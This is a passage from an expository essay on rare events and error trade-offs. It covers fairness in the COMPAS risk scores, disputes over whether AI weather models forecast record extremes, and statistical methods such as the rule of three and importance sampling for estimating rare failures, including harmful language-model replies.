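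Chouldechova cites a related result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about scores instead of alarms. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated in each group cannot also have equal group averages both among people who experience the event and among people who do not.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case is COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

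Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from the same data and confirmed the factual claims on both sides. The scores were approximately calibrated, and precision was about equal for Black and white defendants whenever the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or more. Both error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

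The identity explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. With equal precision and equal miss rates, these base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. Chouldechova's regression implies actual rates of about 45% and 23%, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Using a different cut-off for each group could have changed how the imbalance was divided between false positives and misses.

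Each side has a reasonable concern. A judge who reads "high risk" needs the phrase to mean the same for every defendant, or the label will overstate the danger from one group and understate it from another. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of wrongly getting the label, and that chance was about twice as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova shows how this turns into punishment. If a high-risk label always brings the maximum sentence and a low-risk label the minimum, then among people who do not reoffend

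difference in average sentence = (maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If a high-risk score adds twelve months to a sentence, then at the false positive rates above, Black defendants who do not reoffend would receive sentences two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. If the score leads to support instead of punishment, a false positive may be a benefit, and the same gap could then favor Black defendants.

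Chouldechova considers three ways to adjust such a tool. Keeping precision equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would raise their miss rate to about 70%. Equalising miss rates instead would leave false positive rates unequal. The third option is to accept unequal precision in return for equal error rates, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. One way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same calibrated risk can be treated differently because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

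If an error does the same harm whoever suffers it, the cost-based rule recommends one threshold for everyone, but someone still has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. These correspond to thresholds of 28% and about 6%, both well below the average risk in either group. A court that used either threshold would label a defendant of average risk as dangerous. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must believe that wrongly punishing someone does more harm than those estimates imply.

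Both sides also rely on data that record only the offences that came to the authorities' attention. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics she used. Suppose that 60% of defendants in each group reoffended, and that the police caught 85% of the Black offenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show the observed rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in Broward County. If it did, a score calibrated to the records would misestimate the true risks, much as uneven data collection made the outlier detectors flag the wrong people.

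### Equality by making predictions worse

A developer can always equalize error rates by making predictions worse for the group that has the better ones. In the example above, the hit rate was 60% in both groups, but the false positive rate was 4.4% in group A and 17.1% in group B. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer could ignore the model for a random 23% of group A and raise an alarm for each of those people with 60% probability. Group A's hit rate would stay at 60% and its false positive rate would rise to 17.1%. About 114 more people in group A would get false alarms, and nobody in group B would benefit. The surgical model that predicted five days for everyone, which group DRO would select, had the same defect.

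Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, object to such methods, and call randomised predictions ethically unjustifiable for tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. They split the gap between two groups' error rates into the parts from the bias–variance decomposition:

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

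If the available inputs predict the outcome less well in one group, the noise term is larger for that group, and no choice of model can remove the difference. Without new information, a developer who wants equal error in both groups must add bias or variance to the predictions for the other group, for example by randomising them.

The decomposition also suggests better remedies. The developer can reduce a difference in bias by using a model flexible enough to fit both groups, a difference in noise by adding new measurements that are informative about the group with the worse predictions, and a difference in variance by collecting more examples. Chen and colleagues found that error usually falls with the number of examples *n* along a curve of the form *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*, where *δ* is the error that remains with unlimited data. If *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.10 for both groups, a group with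 10,000 examples has an error rate of 11% and a group with 100 has an error rate of 20%. Another 900 examples from the smaller group reduce its error to about 13% without raising the larger group's error.

This answers the objection about making predictions worse, but Chouldechova's identity still applies. If better data raised both precision and the hit rate from 60% to 90%, the false positive rates in groups A and B would fall to 1.1% and 4.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 12.7 percentage points to 3.2, and far fewer people would receive a false alarm. But among people who never experience the event, those in group B would still be almost four times as likely to receive a false alarm as those in group A.

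## A test case: AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasters also face a trade-off between missing events and raising false alarms, and this trade-off is central to a recent dispute about AI. Physics-based models calculate the coming weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI models learn from about forty years of past weather, and the best now have smaller average errors than the leading physics-based models. Researchers disagree about whether AI models can also forecast records, such as a place's hottest July day yet. The first studies tested AI models that give one number for each place and time, and how developers train these models affects how extreme that number can be.

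### Why a mean forecast varies less than the weather

A forecast's expected squared error is its squared distance from the conditional mean, plus noise that no model with the same inputs can remove. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean. Some developers use absolute error instead, which pushes it towards the median. A mean forecast can be right on average without ever reaching the level that sets off an alarm, like the constant river forecast of 2 m.

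The law of total variance describes the same effect across many forecasts. Each outcome is a conditional mean plus a remainder that averages zero whatever the mean is. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

variance of the weather = variance of the conditional means + average variance around them

Unless the weather is perfectly predictable, the last term is positive, so the forecasts must vary less than the weather. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a perfect forecaster can predict a third of that variance. The outcome exceeds 1.64 on 5% of days. The forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.58, so they exceed 1.64 on about 0.2% of days, or roughly once for every 22 times the outcome does. The forecasts are still unbiased, since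 on days with a forecast of 1, for example, the outcomes average 1.

The weather becomes less predictable further ahead, so mean forecasts should predict fewer extremes at longer range. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) counted how often several models forecast a record over land in 2020. The AI model FuXi forecast 1,096 record winds two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, when 2,676 occurred. The physics-based model's count rose only slightly, from 4,438 to 4,681. Another AI model, Pangu-Weather, also forecast slightly more record winds at ten days than at two, so not every AI model behaves like an ideal mean forecast.

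### The finding that started the dispute

In August 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues presented the first systematic test of forecasts of record-breaking weather in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took past weather from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. For each of 244,450 land grid cells and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the years most of the AI models had trained on. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

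The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models were better on wind at nearly all ranges. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every range, with its largest lead in the first few days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

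The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had an implicit limit near the most extreme value in their training data, which physical equations don't have. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because those learn from the same historical data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

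### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch and colleagues point out that if people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, the best strategy is to always predict one. They use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for the choice a careful forecaster must then make between honest forecasts and a good reputation.

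Their simulation shows how strong the effect can be. The first three rows of the table give the errors from that simulation, and the last row and the column of shares follow from the same set-up.

| Forecast | Share of forecasts above 1.64 | Squared error, all days | Squared error, days with an outcome above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.2% | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0% | 0.99 | 4.30 |
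| Conditional mean plus 2.5 | 93% | 6.96 | 1.61 |
| One random run from the correct range of outcomes | 5% | 1.33 | 2.8 |

The forecaster who adds 2.5 to every forecast does ten times worse than the perfect one over all days but does better on the extreme days.

The same example shows that the AI models' growing errors are not evidence for an implicit cap, though they are compatible with one. When the outcome is *y*, the perfect forecast is *y*/3 on average, so it falls short by 2*y*/3, which is 1.1 for an outcome of 1.64 and 2 for an outcome of 3. These errors grow in proportion to the outcome, as the AI models' errors did, even though the forecasts have no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

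HRES follows one possible course of the weather instead of averaging over many, so its forecasts swing more widely, but this alone does not explain its success on record days. As the last row of the table shows, a random run forecasts extremes as often as they occur but is less accurate than the mean forecast even on extreme days, because its swings away from the mean are unrelated to those of the real weather. This is true of any selection of days, provided that both forecasts use the same information. If HRES is more accurate on record days, then it must lean towards extremes, have better information, or benefit from the way the researchers checked the forecasts, or else the AI models must fall short of the true conditional mean. The last explanation is closer to what Zhang and colleagues believe.

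Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other checks. They compared hits and false alarms over a range of alarm thresholds, and HRES did better there as well. They also compared errors in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting cases by forecast does not favor models that exaggerate, and HRES still had smaller errors.

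### Three ways to score the same forecasts

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the score directly. Zhang was also the first author of the earlier study, so he was partly re-examining his own result. The researchers compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts one to ten days ahead in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis, an estimate of the current weather, and the researchers checked all the forecasts against analyses of the same kind.

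The dilemma comes from a score called the outcome-weighted error, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)² over only those cases in which a record occurred. Misses and inaccurate hits therefore raise the score, but false alarms don't affect it.

The threshold-weighted error comes from Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*. It splits the squared error into a part for values below the threshold and a part for values above it, and keeps only the upper part. Let *x* and *y* be the forecast and the outcome, both measured from the old record, so that positive values lie beyond it. Then

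- a hit costs (*x* − *y*)²
- a miss costs *y*²
- a false alarm costs *x*² + 2*x*|*y*|
- a case with no record forecast or observed costs nothing.

Here are the scores for four days in a town with a record of 40°C.

| Forecast | Outcome | Type | Squared error | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42°C | 43°C | hit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 38°C | 42°C | miss | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 42°C | 38°C | false alarm | 16 | ignored | 12 |
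| 35°C | 38°C | no record | 9 | ignored | 0 |

The false alarm is penalized three times as heavily as the miss, although both forecasts are 4°C wrong. This follows from Taggart's requirement that the conditional mean should still get the best expected score. If 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, the mean is 40°C, so a forecast of a record must not have a better expected score than a forecast of 40°C. A forecast of 42°C scores better than one of 38°C only if the chance of 42°C is above 75%. These weights are wrong for a town where a missed heatwave kills people and a false alarm is only a nuisance.

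The remaining score measures how much someone could learn from a forecast if they knew how to interpret it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had introduced it in June in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They use what happened after similar forecasts from the same model to convert each forecast into probabilities for different outcomes, then score the probabilities for values beyond the record. In Lerch and colleagues' example, a forecast of 1 is well below 1.64, but the outcome exceeds 1.64 after 22% of such forecasts, compared with 5% of the time overall. A forecaster who knows this can issue a warning even though the forecast itself is not extreme. On this score, GraphCast beat HRES in 2020 for every kind of record and at every lead time that the June paper tested.

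In the October comparison, the models ranked differently on the three scores. HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error at all ranges, as Zhang and colleagues had found. On the threshold-weighted error, HRES was much worse than every AI model at longer ranges, and Aurora was generally best. After the conversion to probabilities, HRES was best only at short range. At longer ranges, Aurora and GraphCast were better than HRES for cold records, and Aurora was best for heat records at ten days.

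### What the physics-based model gains and loses

The counts for record heat account for most of the disagreement. The last column shows how much of each model's threshold-weighted error came from false alarms.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Records forecast per 100 observed | Error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 | 59% |
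| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 | 31% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. HRES therefore caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms, or about 3.4 for each additional record. Someone using the forecasts unadjusted should prefer HRES if a missed record is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and Aurora otherwise. For deadly heat, many people would choose HRES on these figures. But a weather service could instead issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast came within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records and raise more false alarms.

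Whether that would work depends on how well the forecasts separate record days from others. Biegert and colleagues measured this by splitting the score into three parts. For squared error, the split is

average squared error = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

The last two parts come from recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each one with the average outcome that followed it. Discrimination is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, and miscalibration is the average squared change that recalibration makes. In Lerch and colleagues' example, the perfect forecaster's error is 1 − 0.33 + 0 = 0.67. The forecaster who adds 2.5 has an error of 1 − 0.33 + 6.25 = 6.92. Their discrimination is identical, and anyone who noticed the bias could subtract 2.5 to get the perfect forecaster's forecasts.

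Biegert and colleagues applied the same kind of split to the threshold-weighted error. Discrimination was similar for all four models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference between models came from miscalibration, which increased steeply with forecast range for HRES and much less for the AI models.

This result comes from judging HRES by a standard for mean forecasts. The random run in the earlier table has an error of 1 − 0.11 + 0.44 = 1.33, so it counts as miscalibrated even though it comes from exactly the right range of outcomes. We should therefore expect some miscalibration from HRES, which is also a single run. But its surplus of heat records is a real fault, because even a random run would forecast about as many records as occur. HRES had no such surplus for cold and wind, where it forecast 95 and 99 records for every 100 that occurred. Forecasting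 too many extremes can therefore help explain its success on heat records, but not on cold or wind records.

### Which weather counts as true

HRES also outperformed versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather designed for everyday forecasting when Zhang and colleagues checked all of them against HRES's own analysis. In their main comparison, they had followed common practice and checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Both datasets estimate the real weather, but HRES's analysis has finer detail and comes from a newer model, so the choice of reference data was another possible explanation for HRES's lead.

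But in that second comparison, the old limits still came from ERA5, while the researchers looked for values beyond them in HRES's analysis. They found 338,235 wind records in 2020, compared with 53,345 in ERA5, so at least 84% of the records in HRES's analysis are not records in ERA5. Many may come from places where HRES's analysis is usually windier than ERA5. HRES would get these cases right by reproducing its own usual conditions, without predicting unprecedented weather. Biegert and colleagues combined the two data sets in the same way and acknowledge that their choice slightly favours HRES.

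Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference data matters by rescoring two-day forecasts from 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the same forecasts and ERA5 heat records and changed only the temperatures used to measure the errors. Measured against ERA5 temperatures, the typical error was 2.27°C for HRES and 1.42°C for GraphCast. Measured against HRES's analysis, it was 0.87°C for HRES and 1.40°C for GraphCast, so the ranking reversed. The ranking also reversed when they selected cases in which both models had forecast a heat record, as Zhang and colleagues had done to avoid the dilemma.

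For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records with every data set used. But when measured against ERA5, the AI models did better than HRES in cases where both had forecast a record wind, so even this result depends partly on how the cases are selected. The wind result is still the best remaining evidence that HRES has a real advantage on some records. The evidence for an advantage on heat records is much weaker.

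### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A single-number forecast cannot be both a good estimate of the mean and a realistic picture of extremes. Weather services therefore run ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or vary in other ways. If 10 of 50 members exceed a record, the service can forecast a 20% chance of breaking it, even if the average of the members is well below the record.

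One can build an ensemble from an AI model trained to give single forecasts by adding small disturbances to its starting conditions. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this 50 times for each of three such models, using four kinds of disturbance. Simple random noise worked about as well as disturbances designed to grow quickly in the atmosphere. The resulting ensembles narrowed the gap to the physics-based ensemble, but it still did better, as did an AI model trained to forecast probabilities.

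Training for probabilities requires a different loss. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, which for an ensemble is

average distance between members and outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

The second term rewards spread, as long as the spread matches the real uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10. An ensemble with every member at 5 scores 5 − 0 = 5. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10 scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and lower scores are better. Training on this score therefore discourages a model from predicting only the mean.

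*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles of this kind on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The AI systems are WeatherNext2, which trains on the score just described, and WeatherGen, which generates possible weather by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. The physics-based ensemble is the European Centre's, with 50 members. The paper also tests a corrected version, in which a simple statistical formula adjusts the mean and spread at each place using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

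| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column of results gives the range over different forecast lengths, and the other two are for three days ahead. In about two of every five record cases, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was as hot as the actual temperature. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 members of that ensemble even in the forecast made twelve hours earlier, while the AI ensembles assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

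The first column counts only record cases, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it too. A record would almost never exceed every member of an absurdly wide ensemble. WeatherNext2 also had 64 members, which gives it a slightly better chance of including an extreme value, so the other two columns are more important. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for a record and 0 for none, and it includes every case. WeatherNext2 had the best Brier score and forecast almost exactly the right number of records.

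The corrected physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext2, but only by forecasting too many, roughly 139 for every 100 that occurred. This means that many of the raw ensemble's misses came from bias and too little spread, which a formula can fix. The AI ensembles still beat the corrected version on scores that count false alarms, which suggests that their forecasts also contained better information about when records would occur.

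Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier studies compared two different kinds of forecast, a mean and a single run. They attribute HRES being above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases to the fact that a single run does not shrink towards the mean. This cannot fully explain the result, because a random run would be above the average only half the time, even on record days. HRES had finer resolution than the ensemble in 2022, and the study checked forecasts against HRES's own analysis, so the representation of local terrain shared by HRES and its analysis probably contributed.

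The study's ranking also depends on the reference. In 2022, HRES's analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some forecast times. When they used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, WeatherNext2 again did better than the physics-based ensemble. Its Brier score for records was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. But 50–52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast covers a whole grid cell. Still, someone who cares about the temperature at a particular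 place should expect far more misses than the table shows.

### How far beyond the training data

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, in a single year. Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same year but added cold and wind, and tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. Their main score resembles the threshold-weighted error, but it applies to probabilities and does not penalise false alarms three times as heavily. At two days ahead, all four systems beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, by 18–34%, and on cold records, by 34–41%. Three of them beat it on wind by 16–19%, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse.

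For heat more than two standard deviations past the old record, the AI advantage at two days grew to 55–62%. This is limited evidence that AI models can forecast unprecedented weather, because only 28 cases reached that level and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times too often, at least when judged against ERA5 temperatures. Most of the AI systems' gain came from avoiding those false alarms, and three of the four did worse than the ensemble on the 28 cases. The results for extreme cold are more encouraging. At the same distance past the record, all four had smaller errors than the ensemble on the 203 cases that occurred, and WeatherNext2's errors were about half as large as the ensemble's.

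Even in these cases, the models may have trained on similar weather. A temperature of 40°C was a record for London in 2022, but it is ordinary in summer in parts of Spain, so global training data includes many such days. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar events in other regions. The training data may also have included equally extreme weather in the same place. Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017, but WeatherNext2 had trained on data up to 2021, so a "record" in 2022 could be milder than a day in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting records against all the years up to 2021.

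The studies therefore test how well models forecast weather that breaks local records, which is what a town needs to know, but they do not isolate extrapolation beyond the training data. A more direct test would be to remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it could still forecast them. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments and say that their own results do not rule out a limit on how far AI models can extrapolate.

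## Why an unbiased estimate of failure does not show that a system is safe

The weather studies had tens or hundreds of thousands of records to check forecasts against. Someone who tests a medical device or a language model before release may see no serious failures and must decide what their absence means.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, independently each time, and many testers each run 1,000 trials. Each tester estimates the failure rate as the number of failures divided by 1,000. Averaged over all testers, these estimates equal 1 in 10,000, so the rule is unbiased. But the chance that a given tester sees no failure is

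0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

About 90% of testers therefore estimate the failure rate as zero. Another 9% see one failure and estimate 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high, and the remaining 0.5% are even further off. Nobody estimates the true rate of 1 in 10,000, because the smallest nonzero estimate that 1,000 trials can give is 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, even though most testers saw no failures.

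The estimates for released systems are also biased if companies use the test to decide which systems to release. If companies release only systems that passed 1,000 trials without a failure, every released system has an estimated failure rate of zero, whatever its true rate. Systems whose failure rates were overestimated are not released, so their estimates no longer balance these zeros.

### The rule of three

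A tester who sees no failures can still work out how high the failure rate might plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

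The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests will show no failures. The chance that a particular system is safe also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Good systems often fail this test too. One that fails once in 20,000 uses fails half as often as the standard allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 uses.

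### Harms of very unequal size

Counting failures ignores how much harm each one causes. Suppose 1 use in 100 causes a minor error costing €10, and 1 in 10,000 causes a serious failure costing €1 million. The average harm per use is €0.10 + €100 = €100.10, and the average harm in a random sample of uses is an unbiased estimate of it. But if many testers each run 1,000 trials, about nine in ten will see no serious failure and will estimate the harm at around €0.10 per use, a thousand times too low. A tester who sees one serious failure will estimate about €1,000, ten times too high.

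The usual margin of error does not account for failures missing from the sample, because testers calculate it from the spread of the harms they observed. A tester who saw only ten minor errors, and not the expensive failure, would report an average harm of €0.10, give or take just €0.06.

Harms can also come in many sizes. Suppose a harm ten times larger is ten times rarer, from €10 once in 100 uses up to €1 million once in 10 million. Each of these six levels adds €0.10 to the average harm per use, for a total of €0.60. A test of 1,000 trials usually includes harms from only the first one or two levels, so a typical estimate is €0.10 to €0.20, and it rises slowly as the test gets longer.

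### Whether to favour large effects on purpose

The writer tailcalled, in *Information-orientation is in tension with magnitude-orientation*, argues that ordinary statistics makes people disregard big things in favour of common ones. The example is an engineer who monitors servers. Each measurement is the true value multiplied by a random factor, so taking logarithms turns the noise into something added:

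log(measurement) = log(true value) + log(random factor)

Now take a subgroup of *N* cases whose true value exceeds the normal one by *β*. Its average logarithm is higher by log(1 + *β*/normal value), and the noise in that average shrinks with the square root of *N*. The strength of the statistical signal is therefore

log(1 + *β*/normal value) × √*N* / (standard deviation of the log noise)

The subgroup's importance, however, is closer to *β* × *N*. Doubling the signal requires either four times as many cases or, for a large effect, roughly squaring the effect, such as from 100 times the normal value to 10,000 times. The table compares two problems on a server that normally answers a request in one second and whose log noise has a standard deviation of 1.

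| Problem | Requests affected | Extra delay for each | Signal | Total extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common slowdown | 10,000 | 0.5 s | 41 | 5,000 s |
| Rare deadlock | 10 | 5,000 s | 27 | 50,000 s |

The deadlock causes ten times as much delay but has the weaker signal. With hundreds of thousands of subgroups, tailcalled expects analysts to find many trivial ones before the important ones. He or she suggests that people may have to favour large effects "as a deviation from raw probability theory", but allows that this preference might follow from fitting probabilities well.

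The model assumes that noise multiplies the true value, that the noise has the same spread in every subgroup, that cases are independent, and that someone has already sorted them into subgroups. It also assumes that the analyst works with logarithms, which removes most of the weight of large effects. Logarithms are useful because a few huge values make ordinary averages unreliable, but they also change what the analyst estimates. If the log noise is normally distributed, an unbiased estimate of the average logarithm corresponds to a delay 39% below the average delay in seconds.

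Large effects are also easy to detect in this model. Both signals in the table are far above any reasonable threshold, and even a single deadlocked request would have a signal of 8.5. The difficulty is in ranking the problems, but the engineer doesn't have to rank them by signal. The engineer can estimate how often each problem occurs and how much delay it causes, then multiply the two, which puts the deadlock first. Consequences can also determine how much evidence to require, as they did for alarm thresholds. All of this is consistent with probability theory, so explicit weights for consequences are enough for any problem that appears in the data.

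Multiplying a failure's frequency by its cost does not help when the failure has never appeared. If the logs contain no deadlock, its estimated frequency is zero, and so is its estimated cost per use. The engineer could instead use the upper limit from the rule of three. For the €1 million failure, 1,000 trials without a failure would give a limit of €3,000 per use, when the true expected cost is €100. But this method treats every imaginable catastrophe as being as likely as the test allows, so the worst one dominates the decision. tailcalled sees a similar danger for Bayesians who pursue small chances of enormous effects. They come close to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extorts money by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute probability seems to justify paying.

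The case for deliberately favouring large effects is therefore much stronger when choosing what data to collect than when making estimates from it. An engineer who worries about deadlocks should try to cause some on a test server, and can then estimate their frequency without favouring large effects.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling follows this plan. The tester runs an altered system that fails more often, and gives each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one:

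estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of trials)

Suppose the original system fails once in 10,000 uses and the altered one fails half the time, with every kind of failure made more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 trials, the tester sees about 500 failures and estimates a failure rate of 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 3% of the true rate. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million trials to be that precise.

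The estimate is unbiased, but it can still go wrong in the same way as before. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of failure, and the altered system produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 trials. Then 99% of testers never see the second kind and report about half the true rate. The other 1% see one, and its weight of 5 makes their estimate about 50 times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rarest outputs often find none, so the estimate is zero.

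Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful replies. They first asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

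To make harmful replies more common, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference to that activity during generation. A larger multiple produces more harmful replies, but also more replies that the original model would almost never give, which makes the importance weights very uneven. They therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words. The resulting estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

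This comparison left out questions for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so it tested the method only on failures that plain sampling could find. Some of the reported probabilities are far too small for 10,000 samples to confirm. The estimate for the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on a reworded version of the same question. Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to check the rewordings with the highest estimates, and these did produce harmful replies sooner.

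### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A flood above 11 m must first pass 5 m, 7 m and 9 m. If the river has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of the four levels once it has passed the one before, the chance of the flood is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this subset simulation. They simulate many cases, keep the 10% that came closest to failure, generate new cases from those, and repeat.

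In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million plain trials, compared with 100,000 trials run in five stages of 20,000. The staged method needs a measure of how close a case is to failing, and language models have no natural one. SCARCE therefore learns a measure from labelled examples. It converts each case into a list of numbers and scores how close that list is to the lists for known failures.

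The first test used a network that reads handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues distorted 100 images at random and estimated how often the network changed its answer. Plain sampling, with a million distortions of each image, gave an average rate of 0.403%. The different versions of SCARCE gave 0.402–0.403%, while a standard form of subset simulation gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error on individual images was about 400 to 500 times smaller than subset simulation's. But a failure rate of 0.4% is not very rare, and failures had to be that common for plain sampling to provide an accurate rate for comparison.

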